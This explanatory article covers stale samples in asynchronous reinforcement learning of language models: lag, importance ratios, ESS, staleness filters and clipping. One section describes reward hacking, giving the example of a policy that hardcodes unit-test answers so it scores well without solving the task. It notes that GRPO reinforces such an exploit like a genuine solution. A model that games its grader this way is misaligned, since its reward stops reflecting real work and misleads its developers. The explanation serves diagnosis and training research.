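# Stale rollouts in asynchronous reinforcement learning of language models

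## How a language model comes to be trained on samples from an older version of itself

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, one group of processors generates training samples from a language model while another group updates the model's weights. Because the updates continue during generation, the weights that produced a sample are usually older than the weights trained on it. Developers adopted this method because it often cuts training time by half or more, and they used it to train several large models released in 2026 in reasoning, coding and tool use. It also adds a source of error that the older method, which alternates between generation and training, largely avoids.

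### Learning from scored responses

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores instead of by copying texts. The model receives a prompt, such as a maths problem, and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A grader then assigns a reward, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The response and its reward together are called a rollout. For an agent, which calls tools and reads their results over many turns, the whole trajectory is one rollout.

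The model in this setting goes by the name of policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. Training changes the weights so that the average reward rises, and the policy gradient gives the direction of the change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, write it as

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

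The term $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the change in weights that makes token $y_t$ more probable. The advantage $A_t$ is the amount by which the response's score exceeds a baseline. An update therefore makes the tokens of better-than-baseline responses more likely and those of worse responses less likely. The subscript $y \sim \pi$ means that the average is over responses sampled from the current policy. Averaging over responses from a different policy generally gives a different update direction.

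GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a form in which each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards (plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero).

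Suppose the model writes eight responses to one problem and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and the others' −0.38, so a correct response is reinforced more strongly when correct responses are rarer in the group. If all eight had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

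### The same step, synchronous and asynchronous

In a synchronous step, the generation engine loads the model's current weights and generates a batch of responses. The grader scores them, and the learner (the version of the model under training) computes the advantages and updates its weights. Generation then starts again with the new weights. If the learner makes only one update per batch, every sample comes from the same weights it is used to update, so the training is on-policy.

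*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes how many developers generate enough responses for several updates at once, split them into smaller batches and train on each batch in turn. The first update uses fresh samples, but by the eighth, the learner is seven updates ahead of the weights that generated its samples. This difference in updates is called the lag. Even a synchronous loop can therefore train on somewhat stale data.

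An asynchronous pipeline removes the turn-taking altogether. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, built one that runs roughly as follows:

1. The sampler, a copy of the model on its own processors, writes responses continuously and takes up a new prompt whenever one finishes.
2. The grader scores each finished response, which then enters a queue.
3. The learner draws rollouts from the queue as soon as they fill a batch, makes an update and discards them.
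4. A weight transfer carries the learner's new weights to the sampler. The number of updates between two transfers is the synchronization interval, $S$.

Weight transfer has to be quick for very large models. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Meta, reports a transfer time of 2.31 seconds for a model with 405 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it reports 1.15 seconds, compared with 111.65 seconds in OpenRLHF, an earlier framework.

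In this loop, the next update can happen before a rollout finishes. The table shows one long response, split into four equal parts, in a made-up run where the sampler gets new weights after every update.

| Learner's version | The rollout | Lag of these tokens when trained on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Sampler writes the first quarter with version 10 | 5 |
| 11 | Sampler writes the second quarter with version 11 | 4 |
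| 12 | Sampler writes the third quarter with version 12 | 3 |
| 13 | Sampler finishes with version 13; the scored rollout enters the queue | 2 |
| 14 | The rollout waits in the queue | – |
| 15 | Learner trains on the rollout and produces version 16 | – |

The tokens are on average 3.5 updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits this kind of average into the age a rollout gains during generation, here 1.5 updates, and the age it gains in the queue, here 2 updates. If the sampler had kept version 10 until the response was complete, every token would have been five updates old.

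Changing weights in mid-response means that newer weights generate the later tokens, but the full response then comes from more than one version of the model. In PipelineRL, the engine pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues the unfinished responses. AReaL's sampler also discards its stored intermediate results for the tokens already generated and recomputes them with the new weights before continuing. Standard PPO (proximal policy optimization), the source of GRPO's clipping rule, assumes that a single policy generated all the tokens. Fu and colleagues prove that a response generated by several versions is equivalent to one from a single composite policy, so the later corrections remain well defined. Those corrections use the probability that the sampler gave each token when generating it, so the pipeline has to store these probabilities with the rollout.

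### What the lag buys

Most responses are short, but a few are extremely long, and a synchronous step cannot end until the longest one is finished. Conference slides for *AReaL* give the example of a batch in which one prompt takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes each, so nearly all the processors are idle for most of the two hours. Cutting off the long responses is a poor remedy because they are often the most valuable for training, according to *DORA* (2026), which describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan.

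Adding processors does not solve the problem either. A graphics processor generates text efficiently only when it works on many responses at once. In a test by Piché and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, one H100's throughput rose almost linearly up to about 128 simultaneous responses. Spreading a fixed batch over twice as many processors may leave each with too few responses to run efficiently, so that the batch finishes hardly any sooner. A sampler that never has to stop can keep each processor supplied with enough responses.

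The measured gains are large. *MOLT* (2026), which presents a small open framework for training agents, attributes its speed-up to overlapping generation with training and not waiting for the slowest rollout in each step. The table lists its runs alongside those of three other groups.

| Source | Training run | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 1.5B parameters, maths | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.8× |
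| Fu and colleagues | 32B parameters, code | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.6× |
| *MOLT* | 1.5B parameters, maths | 164.8 hours | 68.6 hours | 2.4× |
| Huang and colleagues | Maths with tools, many turns | about 105 hours | about 42 hours | 2.5× |
| Wu and colleagues | 8B parameters, one step | 22.5 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 2.5× |
| Wu and colleagues | 405B parameters, one step | 635.8 seconds | 59.5 seconds | 10.7× |

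Some of these ratios overstate the benefit of asynchrony. The 41.0 hours in the first row are for AReaL's own synchronous variant; verl, a separate synchronous system, would have needed an estimated 33.6 hours, reducing the speed-up to 2.3. The tenfold gain at 405 billion parameters has several causes. When the sampler and learner run on separate processors, each can divide the model among fewer processors, and the sampler can store its numbers in eight bits. With a less aggressive division and no eight-bit numbers, the same model took 240.8 seconds a step, a speed-up of 2.6.

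Faster steps also help less if the model learns less from each one. Piché and colleagues define learning speed as reward gained per sample multiplied by samples processed per second. Asynchrony increases the number of samples processed per second, but the lag it introduces can reduce the reward gained per sample. On 128 H100 processors, their system reached the same reward in about half the time of a synchronous loop that made 32 updates per batch, although they estimated that loop's speed from smaller measurements. In *MOLT*, the asynchronous and synchronous runs reached nearly the same accuracy after 6,000 updates (48.80% and 48.91%). But Li and colleagues varied the maximum lag on a model of 8 billion parameters and found that larger limits slowed early learning, with the greatest slowdown at a limit of eight updates. When they filtered surplus rollouts out of the queue, asynchronous training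 matched the synchronous result with 47.1% less processor time.

### From game players to the models of 2026

Asynchronous reinforcement learning predates today's language models. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) traces it to A3C, an algorithm Mnih and colleagues published in 2016, in which many copies of a game-playing agent ran in parallel and updated one shared set of weights without waiting for each other. In IMPALA, which Espeholt and colleagues published in 2018, separate actors sent their experience to a central learner, which weighted it to correct for the actors' older policies. These agents had millions of parameters, few enough for the acting copies to run on ordinary processors.

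Noukhovitch and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2024, using models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single machine. Three larger systems followed in 2025. AReaL limited how many versions old a rollout could be, PipelineRL updated the sampler's weights mid-response, and LlamaRL scaled asynchronous training to a model with 405 billion parameters.

By 2026 developers were describing the method in reports on finished models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the largest figures. It describes a "fully asynchronous" run for a model of 501 billion parameters, which used about 10,500 processors and generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Meituan used DORA to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which is about the same size. Smaller and more specialized projects also use the method. The model in *Training Large Language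 Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) learned from rollouts that were at most two updates old.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes fully asynchronous training, and it identifies a side effect unrelated to old weights. Short trajectories finish first, so a learner that takes rollouts in order of arrival will start on a batch with too many short ones and may learn a false link between length and reward. Solar Open 2's training therefore takes length into account when selecting batches.

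### Exploits, and three shapes of reward curve

Stale samples are one reason a reward curve may mislead. Another is that the training grader, the program or model whose score serves as the reward, usually checks only part of what the developer wants. For coding tasks, AReaL's grader extracts the program from a response and runs unit tests on it. If a prompt asks for a function that sorts lists and the tests try it on three lists, a response that stores the three expected answers passes every test but cannot sort any other list.

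This is an exploit, which is behaviour that earns a high score from the training grader without achieving the intended result. Learning such behaviour is called reward hacking. An independent measure, such as testing on new lists that training never uses, would expose the exploit immediately, but GRPO cannot detect it because it uses only the rewards. If seven of eight responses try to solve the task properly and fail while the eighth stores the answers, the eighth gets the same advantage of +2.65 as a genuine solution would in the earlier example.

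Sampler lag and reward exploits can both produce strange reward curves, and two common shapes are plateaus and jumps. In a plateau, reward stays level for a long stretch while training continues. Lag can cause a plateau by slowing learning, but so can an exploit that works only on a fixed share of the prompts. A jump is a sudden rise in reward. It may mean that the policy has learned an exploit, or only that a sampler running on old weights has received new ones.

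The third shape, collapse, is a sudden, severe fall in reward from which the run does not recover. *GAC* (2026), a study of gradient behaviour in asynchronous GRPO, found that asynchronous training is substantially more prone to collapse than synchronous training. But reward also drops sharply, at least for a time, when a developer fixes the grader and an exploit the policy relied on no longer earns reward.

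The training reward curve also lags behind the learner, because the reward logged at each update comes from rollouts generated by an older policy. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the sampler version that first shows it, to avoid confusing the time it was logged with the learner's current update. Someone who matches a jump in reward to the update at which it was logged may pick the wrong update and attribute the jump to the wrong change in the pipeline.

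A correct diagnosis matters because stale samples and a faulty grader need different fixes. A better grader does not make the samples more recent, and shortening the lag leaves the faulty grader in place and may even help the policy learn the exploit faster.

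## Measuring and limiting how stale the samples are

Two rollouts with the same lag can be stale to different degrees. Lag is the number of updates since the rollout was generated, and how far each update moves the policy depends on the learning rate. To a first approximation, doubling the learning rate doubles the change in each token's log-probability, so a rollout that is four updates old at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is about as stale as one that is eight updates old at 10⁻⁶. The unit used to measure lag also varies. Fu and colleagues count training steps, each of which contains several updates. With four updates per step, a limit of eight steps would allow a lag of 32 updates.

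Lag also tends to be higher for harder prompts, because their responses are longer and so more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive. In one of the *DORA* runs, the lagged responses had a median of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for the others. Responses with a lag of one passed 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for those with a lag of zero, but the gap vanished when *DORA* compared prompts of similar difficulty. The lower pass rate therefore came mainly from harder problems rather than old weights. This comparison covers only the quality of the samples and does not measure how well the learner learns from them.

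### Four quantities to log

The first thing to record is the version of the weights that generated each token. If version $v_t$ generated token $t$ and the learner is at version $j$ when it trains on it, the token's lag is $j - v_t$. Li and colleagues define the lag of a whole response of $T$ tokens as the mean,

$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t).$$

A mean staleness of five updates can describe a response whose tokens are all five updates old, or one whose first half is ten updates old and whose second half is fresh. The mean does not measure how much the policy changed in either case.

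The per-token log ratio does. With $\mu$ for the sampler and $\pi$ for the learner, it is

$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and $e^{d_t}$ is the token's importance ratio. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the learner now gives it 0.56, the ratio is 1.12 and the log ratio is 0.113. The log ratio covers only tokens that the sampler actually wrote. If the learner has picked up a new way of starting a proof that the sampler almost never used, the stored rollouts contain hardly any trace of it.

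The logarithm of a response's weight is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, $\log w = \sum_t d_t$, so small differences accumulate with length. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) gives an example with an average ratio of 1.1 per token. The response's weight is then about 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100 tokens.

KL divergence condenses the log ratios into one average. The divergence between sampler and learner is

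$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big],$$

which a pipeline can estimate by averaging $-d_t$ over the tokens of a batch. The true divergence is never negative, but this estimate can be, because positive and negative log ratios cancel. The verl documentation by Li also lists an estimator called K3, which averages $e^{d_t} - d_t - 1$. It has the same expected value, and no token's term can fall below zero. Take two tokens with ratios of 1.1 and 1/1.1. The plain estimate is exactly zero, as if nothing had changed, while K3 gives 0.0045.

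KL per token is an average over the batch, so it does not grow with response length, and it can be the same whether every response has drifted a little or a few have drifted a lot.

Effective sample size (ESS) is sensitive to both. For a batch of $B$ responses with weights $w_1, \dots, w_B$,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose that seven responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 8. The weights add up to 15 and their squares to 71, so the ESS is 225 / 71, or about 3.2 out of 8. One response carries 53% of the total weight. According to Huang and colleagues, if the weights are only weakly correlated with the responses' gradients, the variance of the weighted gradient is roughly the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the ESS. The update from this batch of eight would then be about as noisy as one from three equally weighted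 responses.

ESS can also be misleading. It depends only on how unequal the weights are, so eight weights of 0.01 give a perfect score of 8 even though each response is 100 times less likely under the learner than under the policy that sampled it. It counts responses with an advantage of zero, which contribute nothing to the policy gradient. A small batch may have a high ESS only because it contains none of the rare, very large weights. Capping the weights at 2 raises the ESS in the example from 3.2 to 7.4 although the policies are just as far apart, so the log should use the uncapped weights.

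Huang and colleagues divide ESS by the batch size and log the resulting ESS ratio because it drops before training collapses in their runs. The ratio can be below 1 even in on-policy training, partly because the sampler and learner compute slightly different probabilities. They therefore measure the ratio in the first on-policy step and compare later values with it.

### How a small difference per token becomes a large one per response

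A second example shows why KL and ESS can disagree. Suppose that each token's log ratio contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that most ratios lie between 0.98 and 1.02. The variances of independent terms add up. For a response of 4,000 tokens, the log weight has a variance of

$$s^2 = 4{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 1.6.$$

A sum of so many small terms is close to normally distributed, which makes the weights lognormal. If the log weight has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average weight is $e^{m + s^2/2}$ and the average squared weight is $e^{2m + 2s^2}$. In a large batch the ESS ratio therefore approaches

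$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{B} \approx \frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-s^2} = e^{-1.6} \approx 0.20.$$

A batch of 128 such responses is worth about 26 equally weighted ones. With 1,000 tokens per response, the ratio would be 0.67.

The KL divergence in the same example is about half the per-token variance, or 0.0002. Li's documentation gives a typical range of 0.001 to 0.01 for the K3 threshold above which a pipeline discards a response. A response with a divergence of 0.0002 would be well below that threshold, even though the batch has lost four-fifths of its effective size.

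If the noise came entirely from lag, doubling the learning rate at the same lag would roughly double each log ratio and quadruple the variance, to 6.4. The ESS ratio would then fall from 0.20 to below 0.002, so in a batch of 128 a single response could dominate the update. The logged version lag would not show this change. Log ratios in real responses are unlikely to be fully independent. Where neighbouring tokens drift in the same direction, the variance is larger than this calculation gives and the ESS is smaller.

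### Separating lag from training-inference mismatch

A low ESS does not prove that the samples are old. The generation engine and the training engine can assign slightly different probabilities to a token even when they run the same version of the model, and this training-inference mismatch alone could produce the noise of 0.02 in that example.

The log ratio can be split into two parts. If version $v$ generated a token and the learner is now at version $j$, then

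$$\log\frac{\pi_j^{\text{train}}}{\pi_v^{\text{gen}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_j^{\text{train}}}{\pi_v^{\text{train}}}}_{\text{lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_v^{\text{train}}}{\pi_v^{\text{gen}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The lag term compares two versions of the weights on the same engine, and the mismatch term compares two engines running the same version. Computing both terms requires three probabilities for each token. The table gives made-up values for a token generated by version 10 that the learner trains on at version 15.

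| Probability | Value | How the pipeline gets it | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation engine, version 10 | 0.50 | Stores it during generation | Mismatch |
| Training engine, version 10 | 0.49 | Scores the response again with the old weights | Lag and mismatch |
| Training engine, version 15 | 0.56 | Computes it for the update | Lag |

The full ratio is 0.56 / 0.50 = 1.12. Lag contributes a factor of 0.56 / 0.49 = 1.14 and mismatch a factor of 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98, so here the mismatch offsets some of the lag's effect on the full ratio.

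Pipelines often lack the middle value. The training library verl can store three probabilities per token, but it computes the middle one, called "old", with the learner's weights at the start of training on a batch. The change from the sampler's probability to "old", which Li calls Drift 1, therefore includes both the engine mismatch and all the lag that built up before the batch arrived. Drift 2 includes only the updates made on the batch itself. In the table's example, Drift 1 would be 1.12 and Drift 2 would start at 1. A developer who assumed Drift 1 measured only engine mismatch would wrongly attribute five updates of lag to the engine. AReaL also computes its middle probability when the batch reaches the learner.

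The true middle value is hard to get if the sampler changes weights mid-response, because each part of the response then needs a different old version of the weights. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, consider it infeasible to keep the checkpoints this requires, so they drop the middle term and use only the full ratio. That ratio corrects for both effects together but cannot separate them.

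A spot check takes much less compute. Right after a weight transfer, the sampler and learner hold the same version of the weights. If the sampler generates a few responses and the learner scores them before its next update, any difference in their log probabilities comes from mismatch between the two engines. Repeating the check during a run shows whether this mismatch is causing a growing log ratio.

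Li and colleagues also estimate the lag part separately. When new weights reach the sampler in the middle of a response, they have it rescore the tokens it has already written and compare the new log-probabilities with the stored ones. They call the average absolute change the Prefix Forgetting Score. Both sets come from the sampler, so most of the engine mismatch should cancel. The score leaves out any updates the learner makes after the response is complete.

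### Lag from generation and lag from waiting

Limiting lag efficiently requires knowing where it comes from. If the learner is at version $c$ when a response is complete, the mean lag splits exactly into

$$\bar{k} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

Generation lag depends on how long the response takes and how often the sampler gets new weights. By Little's law from queueing theory, the average waiting lag equals the average number of items in the queue divided by the rate at which they leave. In the 8-billion-parameter runs by Li and colleagues, each update used the responses to 12 prompts, so a steady queue of 60 prompts would add an average of five updates of lag. Once the learner has enough data to stay busy, a longer queue makes the samples older without speeding up training.

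Li and colleagues found slower early learning at larger lag limits in an experiment they call Stale-k. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems for 400 updates, admitting only rollouts with a lag of at most $k$, and varied only $k$ between runs. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems followed a similar pattern to the training reward. Because the experiment measures progress per update early in training, it does not show whether the slower runs would have caught up or which run was fastest in wall-clock time.

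### Limits that make processors wait

AReaL limits lag at the source, by refusing to start new responses. Its sampler may begin response number $N$ only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta,$$

where $B$ is the number of responses per training step, $i$ is the learner's current version and $\eta$ is the permitted staleness in steps. With 100 responses per step, a learner at version 5 and $\eta = 2$, the sampler may start up to 800 responses. The learner has already used 500, so at most 300 can be in progress or in the queue.

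This rule discards nothing, but it can leave the sampler idle because a few very long responses can keep it from starting others. A limit on unfinished and waiting work is also not quite the same as a limit on age, since one slow response can last through many training steps. Li and colleagues note that a similar threshold in their pipeline does not strictly cap the lag of every rollout.

Fu and colleagues tested seven settings of $\eta$ on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on maths for 250 steps. They used standard PPO and a decoupled version, which clips relative to a recent policy instead of the sampler. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

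| Limit $\eta$ | Tokens per second | Standard PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 128,700 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 269,300 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 356,600 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 356,600 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 371,700 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382,400 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| None | 396,800 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Most of the gain in speed comes from the first two steps of staleness. Raising the limit from $\eta = 2$ to $\eta = 8$ adds only 4% to throughput, and removing it adds another 7% but lowers the score with decoupled PPO by about four points. With standard PPO, $\eta = 4$ did far worse than $\eta = 8$ or $\eta = 16$ on all four maths benchmarks in the study. More lag should not help, so that result probably came from an unstable run. The safe limit also depends on the training objective, since $\eta = 8$ lowered the score by one point with decoupled PPO and by more than six with standard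 PPO.

A pipeline can also limit staleness by making the learner wait. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model with up to $k$ off-policy updates. The first, PPO-off-policy-$k$, makes $k$ updates on each large batch. The second, PipelineRL-$k$, sends the sampler new weights after every update, and the learner waits if it gets $k$ steps ahead of the sampler.

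They judged each method by how its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems rose with computing time $C$, and fitted the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the run has made half its total gain, and $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The two methods had similar ceilings, but PipelineRL reached its ceiling with much less computing time because its processors were idle less often. Among the limits they tried for PipelineRL, $k = 8$ worked best. The ceilings are extrapolated from runs that lasted about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours at this stage of the study.

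A limit of eight was the best choice for Khatri and colleagues, who measured progress per unit of computing time, and the slowest for Li and colleagues, who measured progress per update. These results are compatible because a slower gain per update can be worth accepting if the updates come faster. The training settings also differed, so neither result shows that eight is a good or bad limit in general.

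Choosing when the sampler loads new weights involves a similar trade-off. AReaL's mid-response updates raised throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model compared with waiting for the longest response. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which each generation worker finishes its current small batch before loading new weights. The worker avoids recomputing stored results, and every response comes from a single version, so separating lag from mismatch requires only one old checkpoint per response. But the last tokens of a long response come from older weights than they would in AReaL. The system's developers tested it with ordinary GRPO at small lags and do not claim that it tolerates larger ones.

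### Limits that discard samples

A pipeline can instead let the sampler run freely and remove rollouts from the queue. The simplest filter discards those with the highest lag, but this can remove the hard prompts, which makes the reward curve harder to interpret. Li and colleagues held a policy fixed and found that prompts with lower accuracy tended to have higher lag, presumably because harder problems take longer to answer. In their training runs, using this filter led to a higher late-stage training reward than synchronous training but lower average accuracy on six maths benchmarks (39.20% against 41.07%).

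Their own method, PACE, first decides how much to discard. If $N$ rollouts are waiting and the target is $N^{\text{tar}}$, the rejection rate is the surplus as a share of the queue,

$$r = \frac{N - N^{\text{tar}}}{N},$$

or zero if there is no surplus. With 60 waiting and a target of 24, the rate is 0.6. PACE smooths this rate over time and limits it to 0.9, so it discards little when the learner is short of data.

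It then scores each rollout to decide which to discard. The score is the rollout's waiting lag plus a fraction of its generation lag, and the fraction depends on how its Prefix Forgetting Score ranks among recent rollouts. In the main experiments, the fraction is about 1% for a rollout at the 25th percentile and about 99% for one at the 75th. A long response to a hard problem can therefore stay in training if the new weights still assign similar probabilities to its tokens.

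The table gives the average accuracy on the six benchmarks, taken from each run's best checkpoint in the first 300 updates.

| Training method | Maths, single response | Maths with tools, many turns |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| Filter on lag alone | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

PACE kept most of the speed of asynchronous training. In a timing test on six processors, an update took 28.22 seconds with PACE, 26.19 seconds without a filter and 97.01 seconds in synchronous training. PACE's main drawback is that it wastes the work of generating the rollouts it discards, which can reach 90% of the queue when the surplus is large.

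The single-response results are more convincing than the tool-use results. In the tool-use runs, PACE had four processors for generation and the unfiltered run had two, so the filter may not account for the whole difference of almost 19 points. The synchronous run in that comparison was also not fully on-policy, because it made four updates per batch. Li and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they report, so all the figures are probably somewhat inflated.

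### Training on each rollout as it finishes

GRPO needs the rewards of a whole group to compute an advantage, so completed responses must wait for the slowest one, and a filter cannot remove this wait. If seven of eight responses are complete and the last one takes another six updates, the seven gain six updates of lag even when the queue is otherwise empty.

Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), the method of Hou and colleagues, generates one response per prompt and makes it available for training as soon as it is complete. Because there is no group of responses whose mean reward could serve as the baseline, SAO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, and computes advantages from those predictions. The value model has to keep up with a changing policy, so it gets two updates for every policy update.

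Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. Both methods used batches of 128 responses and the same rule for masking tokens with extreme ratios. SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 against 93.5% for GRPO, and 29.8% against 27.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The two methods performed similarly for about the first 400 updates. Developers have since used SAO in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

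It is not clear how much of this gain comes from fresher samples, because SAO changes the baseline as well as the waiting time. Another test in the paper suggests that the baseline is responsible. When Hou and colleagues kept single rollouts, which don't have to wait for a group, but replaced the value model with the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards, the score on AIME 2025 fell to 79.8%, well below GRPO's.

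SAO doesn't have to wait for a group of rollouts to finish, or discard finished rollouts that went stale while waiting for the rest of their group, but it has to store, pretrain and update a second model. The SAO paper also cautions that the results may not carry over to smaller models or to tasks with shorter rollouts, where waiting for a group would waste less time.

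## What clipping the probability ratio does to stale samples

Asynchronous pipelines can limit lag but not eliminate it, so the training objective has to cope with some stale samples. PPO and GRPO rely on clipping, which zeroes a token's gradient once its importance ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. Clipping affects very few tokens in fresh samples but many more in stale ones, where the clipped tokens tend to be those at which the model chooses between different ways of continuing.

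### The clipped objective and its gradient

For a token with importance ratio $r$ in a response with advantage $A$, the objective contains the term

$$\min\big(rA,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

and training tries to raise the average of these terms. The clip function leaves $r$ unchanged if it lies between the two bounds and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which gives bounds of 0.8 and 1.2.

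Only one bound matters for each sign of the advantage $A$. If $A$ is positive, the term equals $A\min(r, 1+\varepsilon)$. If $A$ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the order, so the term equals $A\max(r, 1-\varepsilon)$. The sampler's probability is a stored number, so $\nabla r = r\,\nabla\log\pi$. The term's gradient is therefore $rA\,\nabla\log\pi$ where the term equals $rA$, and zero where the bound has replaced $r$, because the term is constant there. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same cases for asymmetric bounds.

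| Advantage | Ratio | Term | Gradient | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | $1.2A$ | 0 | No further push up |
| Positive | Below 0.8 | $rA$ | $rA\,\nabla\log\pi$ | Push back up, with a weight below 0.8 |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | $rA$ | $rA\,\nabla\log\pi$ | Push back down, with a weight above 1.2 |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | $0.8A$ | 0 | No further push down |

Between the bounds, the gradient is $rA\,\nabla\log\pi$ for either sign.

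If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the learner now gives it 0.03, the ratio is 3. If the advantage is positive, the token gets no gradient, because the learner has already raised its probability by more than 20%. If the advantage is negative, the token gets a gradient with a weight of 3. This weight is reasonable because the learner would now produce the token three times as often as the sampler did. But the weight has no cap, so a ratio of 50 would give a weight of 50. A token whose probability has risen from 0.90 to 0.99 has a ratio of 1.1, so it is not clipped, whatever its advantage.

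In a synchronous loop, every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, apart from engine mismatch, so clipping can act only from the second update onwards. With lag, the learner's weights have already changed before that first update. The token in the previous section's example went from 0.50 to 0.56 in five updates, so its ratio was 1.12 before the learner had trained on it. If the learner's probability had reached 0.61, the ratio would have been 1.22, and clipping would have prevented a positive advantage from having any effect on that token. This holds only if the ratio's denominator is the sampler's stored probability. If the pipeline recomputes the denominator with the learner's current weights, every ratio starts at 1 and clipping silently does nothing at the first update.

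### Rare tokens reach the bounds first

The bounds are relative, so how far a token's probability can move before clipping depends on its old probability. A positive advantage can raise a token from 0.01 to only 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.50 can rise to 0.60. A token above 0.83 can never reach the upper bound, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, express the limit as an increase of at most $\varepsilon$ times the old probability.

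Clipping slows the spread of new behaviour. Suppose that only one opening step leads to a correct proof, and that it has a probability of 0.01. If only the step's own gradient raised its probability, the sampler would need new weights about 22 times before the probability reached 0.50, since each transfer allows a rise of 20%. This takes longer when the sampler gets new weights less often, and the slowdown can look like a plateau.

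The upper bound also tends to reduce the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are. At one position, entropy is $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. If likely tokens can gain more probability than rare ones, the distribution becomes more concentrated and entropy falls. The lower bound instead protects rare tokens, since it stops a negative advantage from pushing a token with probability 0.01 below 0.008.

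*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that negative-advantage samples dominate the policy gradient when training on stale data. The four cases help explain this, because above the upper bound only tokens with a negative advantage keep their gradient, and they get extra weight. In the paper's GRPO experiments, greater staleness led to more clipping, a faster fall in entropy and less stable training. These changes occurred together, so the experiments do not show how much of the fall in entropy came from clipping.

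### Clipping does not limit the distance between policies

PPO's clip is often described as a trust region, meaning a zone around the sampler in which the learner has to stay. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, explain why it is not one. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over the whole vocabulary. With $\mu$ for the sampler, it can also be written as an average over the sampler's tokens,

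$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,|r(a) - 1|.$$

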